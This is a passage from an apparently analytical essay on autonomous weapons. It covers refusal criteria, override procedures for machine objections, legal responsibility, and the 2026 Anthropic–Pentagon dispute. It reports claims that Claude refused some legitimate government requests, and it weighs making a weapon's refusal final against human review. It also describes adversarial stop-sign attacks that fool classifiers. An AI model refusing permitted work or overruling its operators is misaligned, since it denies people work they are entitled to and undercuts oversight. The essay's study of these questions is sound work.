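Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two Australian researchers, think that Arkin's design requires the machine to interpret too much. They propose "minimally-just" AI, which would leave proportionality and the rules of engagement to humans. The weapon would receive its target from outside and check only for a short list of things it must not attack, including protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and signs of surrender. If it unexpectedly found one of these in the target area, it would disobey the order to attack and carry out a preset fail-safe action.

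The word "unexpectedly" gives humans some control. If the captain already knew about a red cross on the barn and had good evidence that the enemy had painted it as a disguise, the cross would not make the weapon abort. Anyone who can add to the list of expected objects can therefore switch off a protection, so the army should restrict who can add to it and record each addition.

Galliott and Scholz consider whether an enemy could fool the recognition software. In one experiment they describe, a classifier read altered stop signs as speed limit signs every time, though to people they looked like worn stop signs. Other researchers tested the altered signs on a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene, and it recognised them every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that laboratory attacks may fail under real-world angles, distances and lighting, but they call for more research.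 They would also publish the software and images so that everyone could test them, which would help an enemy look for weaknesses but also let others find and fix them.

They are less convincing on enemies who shoot at the weapon. They argue that a genuinely protected object wouldn't shoot, so the protection would no longer be needed. But a soldier can shoot at the unit from beside a clinic full of patients, who remain protected.

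The main advantage of the minimal design is that its rules are clear enough to test. An army could photograph a thousand roofs, with and without emblems, and publish how often the software was right. Surrender is harder to test, because people raise their hands, drop weapons or wave whatever cloth they have, often in smoke. Most of the people at risk in a village also carry no emblem, so the weapon might spare the clinic but give no warning about the two people by the barn. The Cove describes minimally-just AI as "an ethical floor", which is about right. It could prevent some terrible mistakes with few drawbacks, but the captain would still need something that detects ordinary civilians.

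### The soldier's duty to refuse

Arkin and colleagues base the machine's refusal of an order on the soldier's duty to refuse. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, requires every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality would be obvious to any reasonable soldier, as with an order to shoot prisoners.

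Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, limits the defence of following orders. Someone who commits a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

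The United States isn't a party to the statute, but its military law has a similar exception. Dahl explains in *What Is a Military 'Duty to Disobey'?* that American military law mainly concerns obedience but allows refusal of a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. Lieutenant William Calley claimed at his trial for the My Lai massacre in Vietnam that he had followed orders, but the court convicted him of murder.

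Engineers can build a unit that holds fire when this duty requires it, but only where the decision depends on a few visible facts, such as an emblem or raised hands. The rest of the duty depends on a person who can be held to account. A soldier risks prison for shooting prisoners and punishment for refusing a lawful order, which discourages him from refusing whenever he feels uneasy. Software can't be deterred by punishment, so somebody has to decide how many false objections are acceptable and set the unit's threshold for refusing accordingly.

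The captain's usual problem also differs from an order to commit a massacre, because her order would have been lawful on the facts she had, but two people have since walked into the danger area. A soldier who saw them would shout "people by the barn!" Most of a unit's objections would be similar warnings, so the soldier's ordinary duty to report what he sees is a better model for them than his duty to refuse manifestly illegal orders. This supports a power to withhold fire while the captain looks, but not one to overrule her after she has looked.

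The duty to refuse still matters for the soldier who operates the unit. If the software reports raised hands, the captain orders him to fire anyway, and the image clearly shows people surrendering, he must refuse. He might not have noticed them without the software's report, but once he has seen the image he can hardly claim that he didn't know they were surrendering.

### Objections in 200 approved attacks

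The following numbers are invented. Over a campaign, officers approve 200 attacks for a unit to carry out. Four of them would hit civilians, and the officers would have refused these four had they known the civilians were there. The unit objects to three of the four. It also objects to about 5% of the other 196, or about ten lawful attacks.

| Rule | Wrongful attacks that go ahead | Lawful attacks lost |
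|---|---|---|
| Officers ignore objections | 4 | 0 |
| Every objection is final | 1 | 10 |
| A review upholds 2 of the 3 correct objections and releases 9 of the 10 mistaken ones | 2 | 1 |

Only three of the unit's 13 objections, or 23%, are correct. Even so, an objection raises the chance that an attack would hit civilians in this way from 2% to 23%, which is far too high for an officer to fire without another look. At this rate, final refusal also has a drawback, because most of the attacks it blocks are lawful.

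Compared with ignoring objections, the review prevents two wrongful attacks but loses one lawful one. Making every objection final would prevent one more wrongful attack but lose nine more lawful ones. If those nine were against parked supply trucks, an army could reasonably accept the loss to save a family. If several were against carriers firing at a platoon, the captain's own soldiers might die instead.

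The review will probably perform worse in practice. Some targets will move while people review the objection. If three of the nine released attacks come too late, the review loses four lawful attacks instead of one. Officers who see ten mistaken objections for every three correct ones may also start releasing every attack. If they upheld only one of the three correct objections, three wrongful attacks would go ahead and the software would have prevented only one.

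An army would also struggle to measure these rates in combat. If a unit objected correctly in three cases out of four, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Testers would need hundreds of staged cases with actors or dummies near the target, including people lying down, partly hidden and in poor light. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article, criticises this debate for treating reliability as a simple measure. In this case, an army needs to know at least the share of dangerous attacks the unit catches and the share of lawful ones it blocks, under each condition, because a designer can improve either figure by making the other worse.

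### Danger to soldiers, deception and careless approval

Final refusal is hardest to defend when soldiers are under fire. A carrier moving at 30 km/h covers 750 metres during a 90-second review, which may be the whole distance between it and the lieutenant. Arkin and colleagues point out that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can accept risks that a human crew wouldn't. This is a good reason to let the unit wait when only the unit is in danger, but not when it is protecting a platoon.

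The captain can respond to a final refusal by using another weapon, which might be worse for the civilians. Suppose the unit's gun can injure people up to 150 metres from the target and artillery shells can injure them up to 300 metres away, so the shells endanger four times the area. If the refusal locks only the unit's gun, the captain could still fire the artillery at a target the unit had correctly flagged as too close to civilians. The objection should therefore stay attached to the target on the shared picture, as a hold does, so that every crew sees it before firing.

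An enemy could also exploit predictable refusals. If the units never fire at a red cross, an enemy can protect an ammunition truck by painting one on it. Misusing the emblem is unlawful, but an enemy who ignores the law benefits until somebody investigates. Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross and watching for repeated misuse. Those checks may take hours, so they could help with a building but not with a truck about to leave.

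The enemy might also keep civilians close to its vehicles if it learned that their presence stopped the unit from firing. A refusal that no officer can override could then put more civilians in danger. Letting an officer review the objection makes this tactic less reliable, although she still can't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. She also shouldn't assume that civilians near a carrier are there willingly.

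Officers may also become careless if they expect the unit to catch their mistakes. In the invented example, half of the wrongful attacks that officers approve go ahead despite the unit and the review. If officers check less and approve eight wrongful attacks instead of four, four go ahead, as many as with careful officers and a unit that never objects. If the unit's refusal is final, a quarter go ahead, so officers would have to approve 16 wrongful attacks to cancel the benefit.

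The drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this risk is real, because people became more confident when a robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. An officer could easily take a silent unit for one that agrees. In the example, one of the 187 attacks to which the unit doesn't object would still hit civilians. Instructors can run simulated missions with the objection function on and off, and compare how carefully officers check in each case.

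### Who writes the criteria

Each of these rates depends on criteria that people wrote. Lowering the score at which a shape counts as a person would detect more civilians but also block more lawful attacks. Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility both to the people who write the rules and to those who translate them into a form the machine can use. This second group has more influence than its technical role suggests, because if an officer writes "avoid endangering civilians", an engineer has to decide whether that means 150 or 300 metres. Devitt, who proposed the advance control directive, wants people to agree on such limits beforehand, so that lawyers can examine them after an incident.

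If an army buys a general-purpose AI model, the company that made it may have built in its own criteria. This was the issue in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which went to court. The dispute was about permitted uses of Claude, not a combat unit's objection to a target, but it raised the question of who decides what military software will refuse to do.

In an April order, the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington, traced the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to contractually authorise mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic says in its court petition that the Pentagon demanded in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on these two uses.

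When they still couldn't agree, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the measures of 27 February and 3 March required federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

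Anthropic and the government both say the military should make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the exceptions concern broad areas of use, and that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

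The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Terms like that could rule out using Claude for the captain's shared map. Anthropic's petition describes narrower terms, which would affect her only if she let a unit select its own targets. Michael may have been describing the company's ordinary terms rather than its last offer to the Pentagon. The same article says that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed, so the restrictions evidently didn't prevent every military use.

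Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its criticism, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

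On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as Formosa Deportiva also reports.

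Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had appeared by early December, so the September ruling stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

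The rulings concern procurement law and free speech, and neither court decided whether a weapon should be able to refuse a target. But the Pentagon's worry about unpredictable refusals would apply to a combat unit whether or not the government was entitled to blacklist the company, because the captain can't plan around a refusal whose criteria she doesn't know. Anthropic's argument about reliability also applies, because a commander's need for a weapon doesn't make its software better at recognising people.

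Neither argument establishes how often general-purpose models refuse legitimate military work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. The article doesn't give the number of refusals or requests, so the refusal rate can't be calculated from it. The rate matters because ten refusals would be a serious fault in 50 requests but a minor one in 50,000.

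An army could write the criteria for a combat unit's objections itself, within the law, and publish as much of them as secrecy allows. The supplier would disclose every built-in refusal it knows about, and neither side would be allowed to change the software during a mission. The Cove suggests that Australia require a new legal review when the model behind a decision-support system changes. The same rule would make sense for a unit's objections, since an update could double the number of false objections or remove the correct ones without changing anything on the captain's screen.

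### A procedure for reviewing objections

The procedure below is a proposal, and its time limits are invented. The unit withholds fire, posts its reason and image on the shared picture, and leaves the final decision to humans. Who can clear it to fire depends on why it objected.

| Reason for the objection | Who can release the gun | New evidence required | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack breaks a standing limit, such as the clinic's no-fire area | The officer who set the limit | A corrected target position or a formal change to the limit | None |
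| Possible emblem or surrender | The captain and a battalion officer, together | A fresh image or a witness showing that the software was mistaken or the sign is false | 3 minutes |
| Possible civilians in the danger area | The captain and a second officer | A fresh image or a witness, and a new estimate of the harm | 90 seconds |
| Doubtful identity | The captain | A different sensor or a human witness | 90 seconds |

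The evidence has to be new because the captain has already approved the attack based on the old evidence. Pressing the button again without new evidence would show little more than that she was still determined to attack. Her original approval also expires after 60 seconds, so releasing the gun requires a new approval based on what she has just seen. She repeats her ordinary checks only where the new evidence could change the result.

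The second officer, like any second authority, should form a view before hearing the captain's. Arkin and colleagues propose that the operator and his superior provide the two codes, but an operator may find it hard to disagree with a captain sitting beside him. An officer at battalion is more independent but can be reached only if the link works. If the link is down, the gun stays locked, with one exception.

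There is an exception when the target is shooting at friendly soldiers. The captain can then release the gun on her own if the unit is holding fire because civilians may be present or the target's identity is in doubt. She still has to look at the image and judge whether the expected harm would be excessive, and the second officer reviews her decision afterwards. The exception doesn't allow her to attack people who are surrendering or to move the boundary around the clinic.

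When the time limit runs out, the attack lapses and the gun stays locked. The captain can propose it again once she has better evidence. The Cove likewise recommends that units set a maximum delay for consulting a second authority. At 90 seconds each, the 13 objections in the example would take about 20 minutes of review over 200 attacks. The total is small, but the objections could all come during the worst half hour of the campaign.

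An override must leave a record containing:

- the unit's reason, its image and the software version
- the new evidence, its source and the time of observation
- the names of those who released the gun, and when each of them decided
- the expected civilian harm and the military advantage, in the captain's own words
- what the attack actually hit, as soon as anyone can establish it

The unit can fill in most of the record automatically, and the captain can dictate her reasons in a sentence or two. The record goes to the legal adviser at once, since whoever later examines liability will need it. The army should also record the objections that officers accepted. Otherwise it would see only the attacks that went ahead and couldn't tell how often the unit had been right.

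At the barn, the fresh image shows an empty yard. The two people may have gone inside or walked round the back, where neither unit has a view, so the captain still can't tell whether they are safe. The carrier isn't shooting at anyone, so she lets the attack lapse and keeps a camera on the door.

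## Who answers for an engagement, and how it is reviewed

Suppose the captain had gone ahead with the attack on the carrier, and the two people had been in the barn and died. Nobody can put the unit on trial, so an investigator would look at the people responsible for it, including the captain, her superiors, the soldiers who operated it and the engineers who built it. The investigator would also look at the state that sent the unit.

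### What the law asks of people and states

The captain answers first for her own decision. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind whoever decides on an attack, even if software proposed the target. The US Department of Defense also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

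Breaking one of these rules isn't always a crime. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a person normally commits a crime only with intent and knowledge. She must mean to cause a result or be aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses her only if she lacked the required intent or knowledge because of it. A captain who sincerely mistakes a tractor for a carrier has therefore probably not committed a war crime that this court could punish, even if she was careless. Her own army can still punish her for carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty.

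Under Article 1022 of US Navy Regulations, the captain also keeps responsibility for any authority she delegates, and must ensure that others exercise it properly and carry out her orders. If she lets the lieutenant direct a unit for an hour, he answers for how he directs it, and she answers for choosing him, for the limits she set and for checking on him. The same reasoning applies when she delegates a task to software. Responsibility here means that she has to account for what happened, though she may be able to show that she did everything properly.

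The state's responsibility is broader. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". A state can therefore owe compensation even if no court convicts an individual. The people who approved the unit and sent it to the village are members of the armed forces, so the state can hardly deny responsibility for what the unit did, even though the unit itself isn't a member. A bereaved family may still receive nothing, because the article doesn't give them a court where they can claim compensation.

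The law of war places much less responsibility on developers. An engineer who deliberately helped an army kill civilians could be guilty as an accomplice, but one who made an ordinary programming error would at most face a civil claim or a contract dispute. Even civil claims are difficult in the United States, where the Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over faulty designs in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition at least gives companies a reason to disclose known weaknesses.

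The Pentagon can set stricter terms for its own software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 makes developers fully accountable for the security and functioning of code they write with AI. A human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. This should help an investigator find out who approved a faulty change, though the guidance doesn't settle who compensates a victim.

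### Command responsibility when the subordinate is a machine

A commander can also be guilty because she failed to stop someone else's crime. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they didn't take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Command responsibility and failure to act*, considers this part of customary law.

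Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes command responsibility a basis for criminal conviction. The table compares soldiers who shoot prisoners with an autonomous unit that shoots people who are surrendering.

| What a prosecutor must show | Soldiers shoot prisoners | A unit shoots people who are surrendering |
|---|---|---|
| The commander had effective command and control of the forces | The soldiers were under her orders | She may have lost control when the link failed, and it is unsettled whether a machine counts as "forces" |
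| The forces committed a crime | They knew what they were doing and meant to do it | The unit has no criminal intent or knowledge |
| She knew or should have known | She had heard them threaten prisoners | She knew an error rate, but not that the unit would make this error now |
| She failed to prevent, repress or report the crime | She left them in charge of the prisoners | She could have withdrawn the unit and reported a fault, but there is nobody to punish |
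| The crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly | Other guards would have kept the prisoners safe | A hidden software fault might have caused the shooting whatever she did |

The biggest obstacle to holding a commander responsible under Article 28 of the Statute is that the article applies to crimes by her forces, and a malfunction isn't a crime. Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so they can't treat the unit as if it were a guilty soldier.

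The knowledge requirement is easier to adapt. The Protocol's negotiators dropped the phrase "should have known", but the Statute uses it for military commanders. Under the Protocol, the captain must have had some information that pointed to the breach, such as a reliability card showing that the unit often fails to recognize surrender. Under the Statute, a court could also ask whether she should have requested a test report she never saw.

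The Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* notes that the Rome Statute's text clearly requires proof that a commander's failure led to the crime, though courts and scholars have doubted whether the doctrine itself requires this link.

Command responsibility still applies normally between people. If the colonel at battalion knows that the captain is deliberately attacking civilians with her units and does nothing, he may be guilty under Article 28. Responsibility is harder to assign when no human subordinate intended a crime. If a drone swarm hunting a scattered tank formation carries out an unlawful strike, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility.

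### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that this difficulty makes autonomous weapons unethical. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives the best-known argument. He imagines a weapon that decides for itself to bomb soldiers who have signalled their surrender. His reasoning has five steps:

1. A war can be fought justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
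2. The designers aren't responsible for the bombing, because they built the weapon to make choices that they couldn't predict or control.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because she ordered the weapon into action but didn't determine which target it chose.
4. The weapon isn't responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. No other candidate is left, so deploying such weapons is unethical.

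The argument would apply if the captain let the unit select its own targets, but it doesn't apply to a target she has approved, because she chose it.

The most practical reply rejects step 3. The captain chooses to send the unit, even though she doesn't choose its target. Suppose tests show that one in 50 of the vehicles it would attack in a farming village is civilian. If she lets it attack 50 vehicles, the chance that at least one is civilian is about 64%. She can hardly claim that a civilian death was unforeseeable, even if she couldn't predict which vehicle would be civilian.

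Sparrow could answer that this makes her responsible for taking a risk, not for the killing. But when an officer fires inaccurate artillery into a town and somebody dies, we already blame him for the death, even though he didn't choose which house the shell would hit.

The reply depends on the captain having accurate information and a real choice. If the army gave her a false error rate, the people who issued it are more responsible. If the colonel ordered her to use the unit after she warned him about it, much of the responsibility is his. Even so, nobody could have foreseen some deaths with reasonable care. Ordinary weapons cause such deaths too, for example when a fuse has a hidden defect, and few people think this makes all artillery unethical. Step 1 therefore seems too strong if it requires a guilty person for every death. It is more plausible as a demand that an army decide beforehand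 who must explain each use of a weapon and put right what went wrong.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept step 1 but think that a person of high enough standing could agree to take responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who accepted responsibility for a fleet of units would have a strong reason to ask about their faults, and victims would know whom to approach. But promising to accept blame doesn't make the general deserve it, and a court couldn't convict him of murder on the basis of that promise alone.

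In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Michael Robillard calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't morally responsible for them. This seems right about today's units, whose outputs follow from choices that people made about data, code and limits. But his argument doesn't help an investigator identify which of a few hundred people made the choice that mattered.

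Existing law may help settle who is responsible for what an autonomous unit does. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, John Danaher points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct the actions of others, and he recommends the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on applying these doctrines to autonomous weapons. For instance, someone who sends a small child to steal is guilty of theft, although the child isn't. A captain who knowingly sent an autonomous unit to kill civilians would be guilty in much the same way. The comparison is less useful if the captain was merely careless, because the adult who sent the child intended the theft.

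### Blaming the nearest operator

Blaming somebody too readily is also a danger. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents with automated systems, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

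The corporal who operates the captain's unit could be blamed for an accident because his name is beside the last command in the log, while the engineers and testers may not appear there at all. If his screen showed a cropped image for three seconds, he had little control over the result. An army that punishes him without changing the screen will probably have another accident.

Elish worked from case studies, so her research shows how people can misplace blame but not how often they do. Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. For example, American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. Officers can also wrongly blame the software for their own careless approvals.

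Devitt, the philosopher who proposed the advance control directive, summarizes the usual conditions for moral blame. The person must have been free to decide, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and been able to foresee the consequences reasonably well. To apply these conditions fairly, an investigator has to ask what each person knew and could have done at the time.

### Three engagements that go wrong

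In a hypothetical example, the captain approves an attack at dusk on a vehicle parked in a lane. The attack kills the driver, and the vehicle turns out to be a tractor under a tarpaulin.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | Her card gave 60% for vehicles under tarpaulins at dusk, based on ten tests; the vehicle threatened nobody | Sent the second unit to look from the other side |
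| Operator | He had noticed a large rear wheel in the image | Told the captain |
| Intelligence officer at battalion | A scout had reported farmers moving machinery 15 minutes earlier | Put the report on the map |
| Head of testing | The latest software confused tractors with carriers more often than the old version | Issued a new card or held back the update |

If the captain sincerely believed that the tractor was a carrier, she probably lacked the intent required for a war crime. But she had time to check and a practical way to do so, so she failed in her duty to verify the target, and her army could discipline her. The other three also made mistakes. If the vehicle had seemed to be firing at the lieutenant's platoon, and an outdated card had given a figure of 95%, the captain's decision might have been reasonable. Most of the fault would then lie with the head of testing.

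Overriding a correct objection raises a different problem because the captain was given a specific warning. Suppose the captain and a battalion officer had released the gun after seeing the image of the empty yard, and the attack had killed both people in the barn.

The captain knew that two people had been walking towards the barn. The new image showed only that they were no longer in the yard. The carrier wasn't shooting at anyone, so she could have waited. The battalion officer had seen only the new image and could have asked for the earlier one. The operator knew that neither camera covered the back of the barn and could have said so. The designers could have made the display shade the areas nobody had seen.

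Whether the captain committed a crime depends heavily on what she believed. Under the invented figures used earlier, an attack that draws an objection has a 23% chance of hitting civilians. That is a strong reason to keep looking, but knowing of that chance falls well short of being aware that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events. If the log shows that she watched civilians go into the barn, however, she knew they were there. A court would then have to consider whether she also knew that the harm would be clearly excessive, as the Rome Statute requires for this crime.

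The reviewer knows that the objection was correct, but the captain didn't know that when she overrode it. Ten of the 13 objections in the earlier example were mistaken, so the reviewer should compare her decision with other overrides, including those that turned out well. If the army punished officers for every override that ended badly, they would soon stop overriding objections, even when a platoon needed help. The unit would then in effect have the final power to refuse, which the army had decided not to give it.

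When a unit fires outside its authority, the captain who approved the attack can bear little of the responsibility. Suppose she approves an attack at 12:06:00, and her approval should expire after 60 seconds. The unit's clock is 15 seconds slow, so its gun stays unlocked until 12:07:15. It fires at 12:07:10, ten seconds after the approval should have expired, and injures a woman who walked 14 metres in those ten seconds and has just entered the danger area.

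The captain didn't know about the clock, and her screen showed that the approval had expired. A mechanic had skipped the clock check after an update because it was optional on the company's checklist. The company's engineers knew that the update sometimes reset the clock, but not that the army used the clock to end permission to fire. The army's testers knew what the clock was for, but had tested the gun lock only with a correct clock. Several people could have prevented the shot, but probably none of them committed a crime. The state should still compensate the woman.

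The captain's position changes if the same unit fired late the day before and she kept it in use without reporting the fault, because she had both the information and the power to withdraw the unit.

The Department of Defense would call the late shot a "failure", a term it defines broadly. The causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and supply-chain tampering. The investigator therefore has to rule out enemy interference before blaming the mechanic.

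### Reviewing an engagement

This review procedure is a proposal, and its figures are invented. It begins with preserving the logs, because a vehicle that keeps driving may overwrite its old video. The operator takes the unit out of action as soon as the tactical situation allows, and nobody updates or restarts it until a technician has copied its memory. The technician also copies the records from the control vehicle, the radio relays and battalion, and notes how far off each clock is.

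The video is too large for the army to rely on collecting it by radio. Twelve hours of video at 8 megabits a second fill about 43 gigabytes, which would take 80 days to send over the 50-kilobit link in the earlier example. If the enemy destroys the vehicle, the video is lost. After each shot, the unit should therefore send a short report and the decisive image, which would take about half a minute.

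The reviewers then reconstruct what each person could see when they made their decision. A complete map put together afterwards would mislead them, because it would include the scout's report about the farmers, which never reached the captain. They need her screen as it was at the moment of approval, the operator's and lieutenant's screens, and the boundaries and holds the unit had loaded.

Reviewers also need to know how the captain used the information. The Cove warns that an army can confirm that an operator followed the procedure without asking whether he was thinking clearly under the influence of the machine's recommendation. A log can show that the captain opened the wide image for two seconds, but not why. Interviews can help if they take place before she learns what the unit hit.

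To identify the software, the reviewers record the model, its settings, the score at which it reports a person, and the version of the captain's written authority, because a version number alone is not enough. The Pentagon's new software guidance should make part of this easier, because it requires developers who use AI to keep records of the models, versions and significant datasets. The reviewers can then run the same software on the stored sensor data. If it gives a different result, they should suspect that an input or setting is missing from the log.

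With this evidence, they can separate four kinds of fault:

| Fault | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and its software | Look at the raw data and run the classifier on it again | A clear image of a tractor labelled as a carrier |
| Shared picture | Compare what people and units reported with what the map displayed | A scout's report that never reached the map |
| Approval | Ask whether the officer should have approved, given what she could see | Firing despite a poor reliability figure and no urgency |
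| Order | Compare the order and its limits with what the unit did | A shot after the approval had expired |

This separation matters even if no autonomous unit took part. NDTV reports that in 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The school was beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Investigators of such a strike have to find out whether somebody selected the school by mistake, a map showed it as part of the base, or a weapon aimed at the base missed, because different people would be at fault in each case.

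When several faults combine, the reviewers should ask whether correcting each one alone would have prevented the attack. In the tractor case, a remark about the wheel probably would have prevented it. A new reliability card might not have, because the captain had already disregarded a figure of 60%.

Soldiers will be more candid if the safety review is separate from any disciplinary case. The US armed forces separate the two after aircraft accidents, and can promise safety witnesses confidentiality. A possible war crime still has to go to criminal investigators, since commanders have a duty to report it. Neither the captain nor the manufacturer should run the safety review, although the reviewers will need the manufacturer's engineers to explain the software.

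The army must decide what the unit may do before the final report is ready. If the cause is unknown, or a fault in the gun lock could affect other vehicles, the army should stop every unit with that software from firing, though they can still scout unarmed. If the fault occurs only with tarpaulins at dusk, the army can ban proposals in those conditions and leave the unit's other authority in place. The captain should be able to impose either restriction at once, but only a higher headquarters should lift it.

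A few successful tests aren't enough to restore the authority. If a fault occurs once in 200 engagements, 100 tests have a 61% chance of missing it. The testers would need about 600 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the fault occurs less than once in 200 engagements. They would need far fewer if they deliberately reproduced the slow clock and showed that the gun now locks on time.

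The reviews also become more useful when the army compares them. The Cove's draft procedure would have each unit record the model, its confidence, the evidence used for verification and any flag on the training data, and a higher headquarters would then combine the records. A captain who sees one late shot may think it was bad luck, but a brigade that sees four from the same software version has good reason to suspect a common fault. The records should include near misses, because an incident that leaves civilians unhurt can reveal the same fault as one that kills them.

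### Legal review of weapons and software updates

A legal review should find some faults before an army fields a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might approve a unit for use against tanks in open country but not for selecting targets in a village. Their approval doesn't make any particular attack lawful, so the captain can't use it to excuse a bad decision.

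The article doesn't specify whether retraining a model makes a weapon new. According to The Cove, Australian policy requires a review when the armed forces acquire a weapon, and scholars are still debating whether software that only supports decisions needs a new review each time its model changes. The software in the captain's units is a clearer case because it is part of an armed vehicle.

The US Department of Defense requires a legal review and new tests when it modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon also needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. A unit designed for the desert might therefore need new approval before it operates in a village, even if nobody has changed its code. The policy doesn't define "substantially", so whether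 a weapon needs new approval depends largely on who judges the change.

Recent American guidance aims to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo of 28 September 2026 says that lawyers should review such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of the memo (*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An army could easily adopt the same approach for a unit that attacks troop carriers, though the memo doesn't cover such units.

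A slow review can leave soldiers using a faulty version after engineers have fixed it, which is a good argument for speed. The Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour. A full legal review of every weekly update would probably become a formality. But the engineers who made a change may not recognise its legal importance, so they shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether it is material.

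An army could use measured behaviour to decide whether an update needs a full review. Testers would retest the software after each update and send the results to a lawyer. A full review would follow if the software gained a new function or type of target, if the army planned to use it somewhere different, or if it became worse at recognising civilians, protected emblems or surrender. Suppose an update raises the share of vehicles that the software recognises from 90% to 93%, but the number of people it misses in 500 staged scenes with one person each rises from 10 to 25. The lawyer should still stop the update, because the unit now misses 5% of the people instead of 2%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.
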